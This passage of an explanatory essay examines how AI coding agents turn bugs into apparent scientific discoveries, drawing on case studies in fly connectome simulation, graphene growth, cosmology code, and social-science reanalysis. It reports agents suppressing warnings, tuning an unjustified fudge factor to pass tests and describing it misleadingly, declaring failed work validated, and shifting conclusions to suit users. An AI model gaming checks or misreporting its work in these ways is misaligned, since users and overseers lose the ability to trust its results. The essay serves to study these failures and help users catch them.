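For five data sets, the scores on the real data were clearly on the "yes" side and overlapped little with those on shuffled data. Five others averaged below 50. The last, caschools, averaged 55.8, but its scores varied widely and overlapped too much with those from shuffled data. A user who ran the agent once on this data set could easily have received a confident "yes".

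Gunsilius and colleagues also reran the agent, but on small random samples of the original data. They first ran the code behind a reported finding on each sample to check whether the finding was at least as strong there as in the report. Then they gave the samples to fresh agents. GPT-6-Luna chose the same analysis again for 10.1% of the samples where the finding was at least as strong and 0.31% of the others, so its choice depended heavily on the result. Correcting the p-values for this dependence reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%.

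This is a very good result, but it took 640 agent runs per finding. The correction also misses some real effects. In another set of simulated trials, where the programme raised employment moderately, the corrected test with 240 reruns detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance.

### Splitting by run and testing once

Splitting by run prevents the leak between windows. The agent assigns whole runs to training or testing before cutting them into windows, so all ten windows from a run end up in the same set. *bioLeak* (2026), an R package, does this for medical data by keeping each person's records together. It can also compare the result with a deliberately leaky analysis to show how much leakage would have inflated the score.

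Some runs may be copies of each other, for example because the agent reused the same random numbers, and the split can still put one copy in the training data and another in the test data. Windows from the same run also aren't independent evidence, even after the split. If the agent tests on 400 windows from 40 runs, a score of 65% looks almost impossible to get by guessing. But the classifier may get all the windows in a run right or all of them wrong, so the score could be little stronger evidence than 26 correct answers out of 40.

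A final test on held-out data keeps the choice among 20 variants from inflating the score. The agent sets some runs aside before it makes any choices, picks its best variant using the remaining runs, and then tests that variant once on the runs it set aside. A classifier that was only guessing would score at least 65% on 40 held-out runs about 4% of the time, however many variants the agent had tried. But if the agent sees a disappointing score, changes something and tests again, those runs are no longer held out.

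Producing new data from a simulation needs only computer time. Once the agent has finished the script, the user can ask it to simulate 400 new runs with new random numbers and test the chosen classifier on them without changing anything. A classifier that guessed at random would reach 65% on 400 runs about once in a billion tries. The larger test also estimates accuracy more precisely. If the true accuracy is 65%, the score on 40 runs can easily fall anywhere between 50% and 80%, but on 400 runs it will usually be within five percentage points of the true value.

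New runs come from the same program as the old ones, so they share its mistakes. If the program has the bug that gives both smells the same input, the final test would correctly show no difference between the runs. The user might then conclude that the fly's circuit can't tell the smells apart, which would be another false finding. A positive control could catch this. If the agent makes smell B ten times stronger and the classifier still scores 50%, the fault is probably in the program.

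## How an agent explains an error as a discovery

After an agent runs a simulation and analyses the output, it usually explains the result. In Kucharski's trial, Claude found a difference between men and women in random data and then suggested reasons for it. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any result, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the result is real. Once they have an explanation, the agent and the user may also stop looking for a bug and start building on the explanation.

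### Two navigation circuits in the fly

The blog post *Simulating Connectomes with Claude Code* describes three cases from one 2026 project in which the agent explained an error as a discovery. The author had experience with connectome data and had built a tool that lets Claude Code query it. The author and Claude spent about a day simulating each of two circuits from the FlyWire connectome.

The first circuit is the fly's compass. It has 46 compass neurons arranged in a ring, and a cluster of active neurons, called a bump, marks the direction the fly is facing. The author wanted to know whether the real wiring can keep the bump going after the input that started it stops.

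An early simulation produced two bumps on opposite sides of the ring, and Claude treated the second one as a fault. The author objected that the anatomy links opposite positions on the ring, so paired activity might be correct. Claude then went further than the author had intended and proposed that 32 inhibitory neurons run a winner-take-all competition between eight pairs of positions, which would explain why the bumps always settled in the same few places. The author accepted this because the work seemed to be progressing, and the two spent a long time developing the theory.

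A literature search, which neither the author nor Claude had done at the start, exposed the mistake. Biswas and colleagues had worked out in 2024 which connection strengths let a bump rest at any angle. The strengths in their model have to satisfy two equations, w₂ = 1 − 2w₁² and w₃ = w₁(4w₁² − 3). Claude had tried rescaling the strengths, but adjusting a single scaling factor can't generally satisfy two equations. With strengths that satisfied both, the fixed positions disappeared. The pairing was real, but the contest was an artefact of the wrong strengths. Asking an agent to search the literature takes no expertise. The author's expertise had contributed to the mistake, because Claude built its theory on the author's correction, which was only half right.

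The next error came from a simplified model with spiking neurons, in which the author and Claude grouped the compass neurons into eight units with identical wiring inside each unit. In most versions the bump disappeared as soon as the input stopped. In one version it lasted for seconds, and they ran several analyses on that version. Then, in a routine check, Claude injected current into a unit outside the bump, and the unit didn't respond.

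The cause was NaN ("not a number"), which a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result, such as 0/0. Claude had calculated the starting currents with a function that returns NaN when the firing rate is zero. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, and the test for whether a neuron's voltage is above the firing threshold is false for NaN. These neurons could therefore never fire, and their silence kept the bump going. Every run had produced a warning, but Claude had suppressed it and the author never saw it.

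Finding this error required testing neurons that nobody expected to be active, but it took no knowledge of flies. Suppose the same bug silenced 140 of the 200 neurons in the example project. The agent could report that the circuit uses a "sparse code", in which few neurons respond to each smell. Real flies use sparse codes for smells, so this would sound well informed. But a steady input of 10 millivolts should make any neuron in that model fire. If the agent gives each neuron that input in turn and 140 stay silent, those neurons are broken.

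The third error was in the second circuit, where 24 neurons turn the compass reading into steering commands. About 18% of their input seemed to come from one another, yet changing the strength of these connections hardly affected the steering. Claude found that 87% of the connections ran from a neuron back to itself, and calculated that each spike would raise the neuron's own voltage by 24.6 millivolts. From this it theorized that the self-connections provide "persistence without competition", because each neuron reinforces its own activity without affecting the others.

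Comparing the 24.6 millivolts with the amount needed to make a neuron fire should have ruled this out, but someone has to think of making the comparison. In the example project's model, 7 millivolts is enough to make a resting neuron fire. A neuron that gave itself 24.6 after every spike would set itself off again each time, which the author says no real neuron does.

The author's experience exposed the error. Software that detects synapses sometimes assigns both sides of a synapse to one neuron when two neurons pass close together. According to the author, this is a well-known artefact, and flies have almost no real self-connections. Removing the self-connections from the data cut the connections among the steering neurons from 7,828 to 999 and the average response to 0.40 millivolts. The remaining connections had no measurable effect on steering.

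### The finding the author kept

After the grouped model failed, Claude gave each compass neuron its own measured connections. The bump then sustained itself for more than three seconds at all eight positions tested. According to the author, neurons with identical wiring fire almost together, so their spikes reach other neurons in clumps and the voltage leaks away in between, whereas uneven wiring spreads the spikes out. On this account, variation that looks like noise in the wiring diagram keeps the compass working.

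The unevenness of the real wiring may explain why the bump lasted, but the evidence is weak. In the first attempts with that wiring, the network either saturated or went silent. The bump lasted only after Claude adjusted the factors that convert synapse counts into strengths and scanned for values that worked. The scan shows that this wiring can sustain a bump at some strengths, but not that the unevenness is responsible, because the comparison with the grouped model changed both the wiring and the strengths.

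The neurons in the bump also fired 250 to 300 times a second, well above the 20 to 80 that the author gives as the usual range in real flies. The author attributes this to the simplified neuron model, but such high rates also make it less convincing that the bump lasted because the neurons' spikes were spread out. In this model, a synapse's effect fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. At 50 spikes a second, a neuron's next spike comes 20 milliseconds later, when only about 14% of the effect (e⁻²) is left. At 250 spikes a second, it comes 4 milliseconds later, when about 67% is left. Neurons firing in step at that rate would still provide fairly steady input, so spreading out their spikes should matter much less. Stronger connections could be the real reason the bump lasted.

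The post doesn't report a run with shuffled wiring, the kind of null model described earlier. A good shuffle would keep the ring but swap connections among neurons at the same position. This would preserve the unevenness but change its pattern. If unevenness is what matters, most shuffled versions should also sustain a bump. The agent would have to repeat the scan of strengths for every shuffle and for the grouped model. If the grouped model also sustained a bump in that scan, the author's explanation would be wrong.

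The author is more cautious about the steering circuit. That model includes only about 4% of the steering neurons' input, and the post lists which results could change when someone adds the rest.

### One explanation for three different errors

*False Summit and Silent Drift* describes a researcher who lacked the experience that helped the fly project's author recognise some errors. The researcher had studied electrical engineering, but had taken no courses in fluid mechanics or heat transfer and had never used the simulator MOOSE. The task was to simulate the growth of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, on copper foil in a hot tube of flowing methane. GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code each built the model in six stages, once with instructions drawn from the literature and once without. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in a single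 request, it never converged.

The study calls a silent failure caused by wrong physics a "false summit". One false summit came from the equation for methane transport along the tube. The correct term is ∇·(ρuY), where ρ is the density of the gas, u is its velocity and Y is the fraction of methane in it. Without the literature, both models used ∇·(uY), which leaves out the density.

In a steady flow with no reaction, the methane fraction Y should stay the same along the tube. The correct term equals Y∇·(ρu), which is zero because mass is conserved. The wrong term equals Y∇·u. The gas expands as it heats from 300 to 1,273 kelvin, which makes ∇·u about 100 per second, so the program removes methane that nothing has consumed. This false loss appeared around the copper, where a real reaction would consume methane. An attempt to suppress it made 73% of the methane seem to disappear. Turning off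 the reaction exposes the error, because any methane loss that remains must come from the program.

The other false summit survived because Claude kept defending it. Even with instructions from the literature, Claude produced three faulty versions of the surface reaction and gave the same explanation for all of them:

| Version | What was wrong | Claude's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First | Growth didn't slow as the surface filled up, and hydrogen didn't remove any carbon | Low Damköhler number |
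| Second | The reaction had no effect on the gas, the methane level was fixed and the units were inconsistent | Low Damköhler number |
| Third | An inverted density formula made growth about 200 times too fast | Low Damköhler number |

The Damköhler number compares how fast a reaction uses up a gas with how fast fresh gas arrives. If it is low, the methane level hardly changes while the graphene grows. This could explain why no methane seemed to be missing, but not why graphene covered 98.5% of the surface within half a second. Dividing the number of surface sites by the rate at which carbon fills them gives a coverage time of roughly 100 seconds.

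When the researcher questioned the third version, Claude defended it. Prompted a second time, it gave the same argument in more detail, and the third time it gave a different argument for the same conclusion. The researcher found the errors by checking the code by hand. GPT also used a low Damköhler number to explain a missing reaction, with and without the literature. The real causes were mistakes in the density formula and the units, and an explanation that fits so many different errors can't help the user find any of them.

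The study's other type of failure, "silent drift", is a wrong value that passes unnoticed from one stage to the next. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres a second, and nobody noticed for 13 prompts because the check at that stage covered the pattern of the flow but not its speed. The correct speed is 3.45 metres a second, which takes a few lines of arithmetic to work out. The tube receives 100.5 cubic centimetres of gas a minute, measured at standard pressure and temperature. At the tube's much lower pressure, this expands to about 1,750 cubic centimetres a second. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives the speed.

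This was one person's experience with one problem, and that person also classified the failures. The researcher had help that most newcomers lack, because the team had already done experiments on the same process and had set a numerical test for each stage beforehand. Still, the case shows that someone without expertise can catch a false discovery by trusting a number calculated in advance over the agent's explanation.

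### A correction that passed every test

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an agent that went wrong even though it had correct answers to compare with. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code through 57 sessions over 12 working days to build CLAX-PT, a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The correct answers came from an established program, CLASS-PT. The agent solved 10 of the 15 recorded problems alone and two more after Nguyen hinted that some numbers were the wrong size. Neither the tests against CLASS-PT nor the agent's own reasoning resolved the other three.

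The longest delay was over a blurring effect. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and the motion of matter has since blurred that distance. In galaxy maps, the blurring is stronger along our line of sight than across it. The squared width of the blur is σ² across the line of sight and (1 + f)²σ² along it, where f measures how fast cosmic structure grows. When f is 0.7, the squared width is 2.9 times as large along the line of sight. The agent's code assumed the same blurring in every direction, so no choice of coefficients could make it correct.

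The agent nevertheless adjusted coefficients for 33 sessions, with errors between 8% and 86%. When Nguyen asked it to consider whether the code's structure could represent the physics at all, it reaffirmed its design. Then Nguyen mentioned that the blurring depends on direction. The agent connected this to a part of CLASS-PT it had already read, and it rebuilt the calculation in one session, reducing the errors to 1–2%.

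To remove the remaining error, the agent multiplied one term by a new number, α, and searched for the best value between 0 and 1. With α at 0.27, all nine outputs were within 1% of CLASS-PT. Nguyen's written rules banned fudge factors, but the agent described α as a free parameter in an existing formula. When Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether it was copied from CLASS-PT, the agent confirmed that it had no basis in either.

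One part of the code still assumed equal blurring in all directions, and α had been compensating for this error. Changing three lines made all nine outputs pass without α. The wrong version had lasted 50 minutes. If it had stayed in the code, the program would have made wrong predictions for universes with properties different from those of the one used to tune it.

Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the study can't show how often a physicist's advice would have been wrong. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) gives a similar account of supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in theoretical physics. They finished a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. But Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match, and when Schwartz asked it in general terms to double-check, it eventually stopped finding mistakes even though serious ones remained.

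### How often agents set evidence aside

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of behaviour in more than 25,000 agent runs, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a liquid by adding chemicals and observing what happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* puts the sample at 619 runs.

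In 68% of these runs the agent ignored a result it had obtained, and in 53% it made a claim without testing it. In 26% it changed its mind because a result contradicted it, though some runs may have contained no such result. These percentages describe how the agents worked, not how often they got the wrong answer. Agents ignored results most often (82% of runs) in tasks with a fixed procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, yet they did very well on the simpler versions of those tasks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are all old now.

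Agents can also describe an obvious failure as a success. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a team of agents attempt four machine-learning projects. Three failed, and a conference for AI-written papers accepted the paper from the fourth. In one evaluation, an agent reported that it had validated the hypothesis and matched the baseline. But the baseline had reached less than a tenth of its published score, and a reported error of zero came from a dummy signal.

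Trehan and Chopra attribute this partly to the agents evaluating their own reports instead of the raw logs. They also suspect that training models to please people makes them too optimistic, but they didn't test this. They studied only four projects, using models from 2025, so they can't say how common the problem is.

Newer models notice more problems but don't always act on them. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents multiple-choice questions about data from single cells, then secretly removed or reversed the evidence for the right answer. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data and still chose it as "the only option left". When the evidence was missing, Claude models, including Opus 5.5, said so in only 35% of runs, and in most of those they gave the original answer anyway. When the evidence pointed to a different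 answer, they followed it 61% of the time.

An agent can reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but most runs that kept the old answer didn't mention a conflict. Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of why they kept it. On the ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. An agent may therefore be most likely to overlook a surprising result when the expected one is well known.

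Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, looked for the step where the reasoning fails. They gave seven models an invented network of 20 genes with one hidden fault. The agent could change the genes and observe the effects. It had to name the fault, then repair the network. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks in one set but identified the fault in only 55% of them. A repair can work by compensating for a fault elsewhere, as α did in CLAX-PT.

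In 91% of the sessions where experiments could distinguish between the possible causes, the agent ran at least one such experiment before answering, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. In a follow-up test, the models read complete records of experiments and had to say which of two causes was responsible. They chose correctly 88–100% of the time when the record included what each cause predicted, but only 51–74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. The models were older and the networks artificial, but the result fits the graphene case, where Claude never worked out how long growth should take.

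### Who has to ask

Agents often give up a false finding when someone asks the right question. Claude withdrew its correlation when Kucharski asked about the number of comparisons, and it answered Nguyen directly about α. When Gogleva and colleagues showed models one result that contradicted their hypothesis, along with what each possible cause predicted, the models almost always dropped the hypothesis.

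The agent could answer these specific questions by checking a count, a source or a prediction. Nguyen's general request to reconsider the design failed, and so did Schwartz's requests to double-check. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that a model rejected its own wrong claims more often when they were presented as coming from somewhere else, but not when it was told to distrust itself. A user can try this by pasting the agent's conclusion into a new conversation as another person's claim.

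A retraction doesn't prove there was an error, though, because models sometimes abandon a hypothesis for no good reason. When Gogleva and colleagues showed models 43 results that couldn't distinguish between the two causes, the models switched to the other cause in 5 to 13 cases, depending on the model. In the fly project, Claude gave up its objection to the second bump as soon as the author disagreed, and the wrong theory followed. A newcomer who asks "Are you sure?" learns little from either answer. It is better to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, such as a line in the original source, a hand calculation or another run.

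Some of the questions that would have exposed these errors are ones that anybody could ask:

| Question | Error it would probably have exposed | Knowledge needed to ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Did you suppress any warnings? | The neurons silenced by NaN | None |
| What have researchers published about this circuit? | The winner-take-all theory | None |
| Where does the number 0.27 come from? | The false correction in CLAX-PT | None, if the user sees the number |
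| How long should growth take at the published rates? | Graphene growing 200 times too fast | Enough to know that growth takes time to calculate |
| Do these neurons really connect to themselves? | The persistence theory | Experience with connectomes |
| Is the blurring the same in every direction? | The 33 sessions spent on the wrong design | Cosmology |

A newcomer is unlikely to think of the last two. A user can partly make up for this by asking the agent for several explanations of a result, including mistakes in the data and the code, and having it simulate what each would produce. The models in Gogleva and colleagues' study had trouble predicting such outcomes by reasoning, but a simulation can calculate them. This works only if the agent lists the true cause. If Claude had listed possible reasons for the self-connections but left out a mapping error, the author would still have had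 to think of it.

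## Why a user without expertise believes the result

A user who can't tell whether neurons connect to themselves still has to decide whether to believe the agent's report. People usually judge work in an unfamiliar field by signs of competence, such as technical language, working code, clean figures and evidence of effort. These signs used to be fairly reliable because they were hard to produce without knowing the subject. Someone who could write a fluent methods paragraph about model neurons had probably spent years reading about them, and after months of work on a simulation they had probably run into most of its problems.

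Choosing a method used to be a sign of expertise. Before running a permutation test, a researcher had to learn that such tests exist, decide whether one suited the question and write the code. Along the way they usually formed some idea of what the result should look like. A newcomer can now accept an agent's suggestion to run one without knowing what it is, and will get the same paragraph and figure as the researcher.

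A professional appearance is much weaker evidence that a project is sound when agents can give it to almost any project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of projects are sound. If 90% of the sound projects and 10% of the unsound ones look professional, a professional-looking project has a 69% chance of being sound. If agents raise those percentages to 99% and 95%, the chance falls to 21%, barely above the 20% for all projects. A reader who still trusts appearance as much as before will be far too confident.

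The user's own effort can also mislead them. Days of prompts, crashes and repairs feel like progress even when the result isn't becoming more reliable. In the fly navigation project, the author accepted a wrong theory because the work seemed to be progressing.

### Illusions of understanding

People are bad at judging how well they understand something, so users may not realize that they don't understand the report, which makes trusting it more dangerous. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic experiments, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants studied examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's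 explanation, and then rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them than before, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. They overestimated this knowledge more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta) or film plots. Later studies also found the illusion in experts and children.

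A claim based on a simulation is usually about a mechanism, and people overestimate their knowledge of mechanisms most. The user in the example project could try the same exercise by writing down, without the agent's help, each step from a smell to the classifier's 65% accuracy. Most newcomers would probably get stuck early, but getting stuck doesn't necessarily show where an error is. Meyers et al. found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion, so part of the drop in confidence seems to be general.

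Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, applied this idea to scientists who use AI. They describe three illusions:

| Illusion | What the scientist wrongly believes | A possible case in the example project |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory depth | That they understand something deeply because they have modelled it with AI | The user thinks 65% accuracy explains how flies tell smells apart |
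| Exploratory breadth | That they are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test | The user never considers questions that need a living fly |
| Objectivity | That the AI has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint | The user treats the agent's choice of 200 neurons as neutral |

Of the three illusions, explanatory depth has the best evidence. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after learning that scientists understood it well, even though they hadn't learned how it worked. In other studies, people mistook what they could find on the internet for their own knowledge, and students overestimated what they knew after answering test questions with AI help. There is also evidence that people trust AI more outside their own field. Messeri and Crockett predicted the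 other two illusions from the way scientists write about AI, but hadn't tested them.

A later study, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, gives mixed evidence on how widely agents explore. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did the whole study 20 times. Claude Code ran about 53 analyses per study, roughly three times as many as Codex or a sample of the human teams, and it planned a wider range of methods. But 39 of the agents' 40 plans used a similar group of 17 to 22 "advanced welfare states", while the human teams' choices of countries varied much more. A user who saw 53 analyses could easily think the agent had tried everything.

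Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, gave 85 participants at European universities one of four AI systems to help them learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those who used a standard language model felt they understood a lot but learned the least. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest learning gains.

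Explanations can have a similar effect on confidence. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts of how an AI system made its decisions. Adding an explanation written by a language model raised their average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and increased their trust in the system. Higher perceived understanding was associated with higher trust, but the study can't show that one caused the other.

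Explanations can also help people who know nothing about a problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) grouped people by how much they knew about the problem the AI had answered. Those who could solve it themselves were most accurate when they saw only the AI's answer. A summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful kind of explanation for people with some familiarity, but people who had no idea how to solve the problem did much better with that summary than with the answer alone. Presenting the answer's merits and faults helped both of these groups and made them less likely to trust a wrong answer. A newcomer should therefore ask an agent for the arguments both for and against its result.

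Nobody in these experiments spent days building a simulation with a coding agent, so the claim that people overestimate their understanding of one is an inference. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that simulations strengthen the illusion, because people mistake a precise model that predicts well for an explanation. In its example from the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most likely, but his explanation was wrong and would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. A newcomer who has only read an agent's answer is in a weaker position than Newton, who had done the calculation himself.

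*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a commentary on that essay, argues that expertise and careful thinking can prevent some of these illusions, and that handing the thinking to a language model makes them more likely. Both papers argue from examples and earlier research, so they don't show how large the effect is for simulations.

### A whale project that went wrong more than once

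AI repeatedly misled Ryan Endacott, a non-expert, during his project on whale strandings. The field data that first confirmed the hypothesis were invented, and verified data then gave null results. The project later produced a warning system, but one further question discredited it.

This was data analysis, not simulation, but the same sequence could easily happen in a simulation project. Someone who has replaced invented data with verified data and accepted a null result has good reason to feel careful. That care makes the data more reliable, but it isn't evidence for the next claim based on those data. In the example project, a user who finds and fixes a bug in the smell inputs may trust everything that follows, even though the fix didn't test the classifier or the wiring.

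Unsourced inputs to a simulation are harder to notice than invented field observations. A user can try to trace an observation to the person who recorded it, and an invented one will have no such source. A simulation is supposed to generate its own data, so nobody expects to find its firing rates in an archive. But some of the inputs used to generate those data also have no source, such as the 80 spikes a second that the agent chose for the smell neurons.

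### An instruction that changed the conclusion but not the estimates

The way a user phrases a request can also affect the conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their immigration study with two other versions of the request. One told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The other told it to explore different defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted that hypothesis. The table shows the average share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis and the number of reports that concluded in its favour:

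| Request | Claude Code: supporting estimates | Claude Code: reports in favour | Codex: supporting estimates | Codex: reports in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Agent told that it believes the hypothesis | 18.6% | 5 of 20 | 26.5% | 4 of 20 |
| Agent told to select supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The instruction to select supporting results raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that were favourable from 10% to 90%, although about 70% of its estimates were still consistent with no effect. Codex's verdicts hardly changed.

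Claude Code managed this mostly by dropping its own standard of proof. With the neutral request, it quoted a rule it had set in advance in 10 of its 20 conclusions. One such rule required a significant effect on at least four of six measures of public support. With the instruction, it quoted such a rule in only 2 conclusions. In one of the other reports, it introduced a new rule after the analysis and counted it as enough that 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the expected direction.

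It sounds convincing that 16 of 18 estimates point in the expected direction, because 18 coin tosses would give 16 or more heads less than once in 1,000 tries. But estimates from the same data, like the 20 classifier variants, aren't independent. If all 18 always agreed, they would all point in the expected direction half the time even if immigration had no effect.

An agent's conclusions can stay stable even without a rule set in advance. None of Codex's plans for the neutral request contained an explicit rule, yet its verdicts barely moved.

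The instruction explicitly asked for cherry-picking, which few newcomers would do. Simply giving the agent a belief had no statistically clear effect, though 20 runs per request could easily miss a moderate one. The study also covered only one question, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The study is still a good reason not to rely on an agent's written conclusion, because a user who read only that conclusion would not have known that the estimates had barely changed.

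### Which of Claude's errors a non-expert could have caught

Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation, noticed a similar weakness. When he pressed Claude on a question for a while, it would give the answer he seemed to want, even if that answer wasn't justified.

The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris from collisions between electrons and their antiparticles. The standard approximations break down at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He chose the problem partly because he was confident he could solve it himself. He limited himself to text prompts and did not edit any files.

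By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft soon looked professional, and its plots matched expectations. Schwartz then read it closely, and the paper eventually went through 110 drafts.

A newcomer with the same prompts could have had the same professional-looking draft. The table lists the main errors, with an estimate of whether a non-expert could have caught each one:

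| What Claude did | Could a non-expert have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Announced that it was ready for the second stage after 7 of the first stage's 14 tasks | Yes, by counting |
| Put formulas in the paper that didn't match its own notes | Yes, by asking for a line-by-line comparison |
| Wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper | Yes, by comparing the documents |
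| Left out one of three requested sources of uncertainty, then adjusted the curve to look smoother | Possibly, but a newcomer wouldn't have known to request all three |
| Stated without proof that one quantity grew in proportion to another, when it grew with the square | They could have asked for the proof but not judged it |
| Simplified a formula in the code by copying patterns from other examples | Unlikely, since it took hours of debugging |
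| Left out the field's standard cross-checks | No, because they would have to know what the checks were |
| Took the paper's central formula from a different physical system without adapting it | No, and Schwartz didn't spot it right away |
| Missed terms that GPT and Gemini also missed | No |

A non-expert who caught only the first three errors would have had a tidier paper that still depended on a wrong formula. All the later calculations followed from that formula. After finding three mistakes, the user might also have trusted the rest of the paper more.

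The figures would not have helped a user without expertise notice the error. Claude's plot with the missing uncertainty looked very good, and Schwartz says the correct plot in the finished paper looks similar.

Claude could usually do the physics once Schwartz told it what to do. He spent hours confirming that the central formula was wrong, but Claude corrected it after one short instruction to derive the faulty part from first principles. Claude ran each standard cross-check in about five minutes once he named it, and each one revealed bugs. A newcomer could have typed the same instructions but would not have known they were needed.

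Claude Opus 4.5 is now old, and the best current models make far fewer mistakes in well-defined calculations. But Schwartz's case was also favourable. He had picked a problem with established methods and could check every step, while a newcomer also has to choose the problem, without his expertise.

### Advice for people who think they have made a breakthrough

Somebody who believes they have made a breakthrough with an agent's help should first remember that most new scientific ideas, including those of experts, turn out to be wrong. A quick first test is to present the work as someone else's in a new conversation, as suggested earlier, but with a different model and its memory turned off. Before reading the answer, the user should decide how much weight to give it. Otherwise they may be tempted to take a critical answer back to the first agent, which may well explain the criticism away.

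The next step takes more work but is much more informative. The user turns the claim into a specific prediction that could fail, then writes down the prediction and the planned analysis before running the test. Publicly recording such a plan in advance is called preregistration. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that preregistration and formal models are well suited to exposing gaps in scientists' understanding.

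In the example project, the user could predict that the chosen classifier will label at least 60% of 400 new runs correctly, and that circuits with shuffled wiring will do worse. If either prediction fails, the user can't easily reinterpret the claim afterwards. If both hold, the user can give a specialist a short summary with the plan, data and code, which the specialist can assess quickly.

One objection is that this advice discourages sound amateur work. Plenty of good science doesn't begin with a prediction. Darwin's theory explained many observations that naturalists had already made, and other scientists describe new phenomena or build instruments. A simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one is also progress, although no experiment can favour it. People doing this kind of work may give up because they can't meet the standard, and careful people are probably more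 likely to give up than overconfident ones. That would be a loss, since some projects by non-experts have succeeded.

On the other hand, a user misled by an agent will find it easy to believe that their work is one of the exceptions. The objection is also weaker for simulations than for theories like Darwin's, because a simulation usually produces numbers that further runs could contradict, and an agent can often do those runs in an afternoon. A user who is still exploring doesn't need to preregister anything, as long as they call the result an idea to test and not a discovery.

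A result can pass these tests without being new or important. The simulated circuit might behave exactly as predicted and only show something specialists have known for years. Asking the agent for earlier work on the same question is a better check than asking whether the result is new, because the user can look up the papers it lists.

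## Checks that separate a finding from an artefact

In two projects at Anthropic, agents produced results that held up. In both, somebody could confirm the results by comparing them with something the agent hadn't made.

Mishra-Sharma's cosmology solver calculates what the afterglow of the Big Bang should look like in a universe with given properties. Two established programs, CLASS and CAMB, already do this. The new solver had to be differentiable, meaning it also calculates how each output changes with each input, which makes fitting the theory to observations much faster. Specialists had built such solvers before, including the one in *DISCO-DJ I* (2023), but this typically took months or years.

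Mishra-Sharma knew the science only in outline. CLASS and CAMB usually agree to within 0.1%, so that became the target. Claude tested its code against CLASS as it worked, which let Mishra-Sharma follow its progress without being able to derive the right answers. Claude made some elementary mistakes, such as confusing gauge conventions (different ways of writing the same equations), before the main outputs came within 1% of those from CLASS. For a while it also tested only one set of cosmological parameters, and a program can match CLASS for one set and still be wrong for others. Mishra-Sharma doesn't consider the solver ready for production use.

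In the other project, Claude designed binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that two outside laboratories made and measured 1,320 designs against 15 targets. The laboratories didn't know which model had produced a design or how highly Claude had ranked it. When each model worked on all its targets at once, 22.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's designs bound and 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's did. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 35.1% of its designs bound.

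Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares these figures with a typical 10–15%. Anthropic calculated that baseline from all the designs in a public database, but it is rough because success depends heavily on the target. Claude's own results ranged from 72 binders in 90 designs for one protein to none in 90 for another. Six targets allow a fairer comparison, because one of the laboratories had also run open competitions for them. Claude's success rate was higher on four of them (28 of 90 against 9 of 245 on a protein called RBX1) and about the same on the other two. Claude's reading list included the results of four of these competitions, which may have helped.

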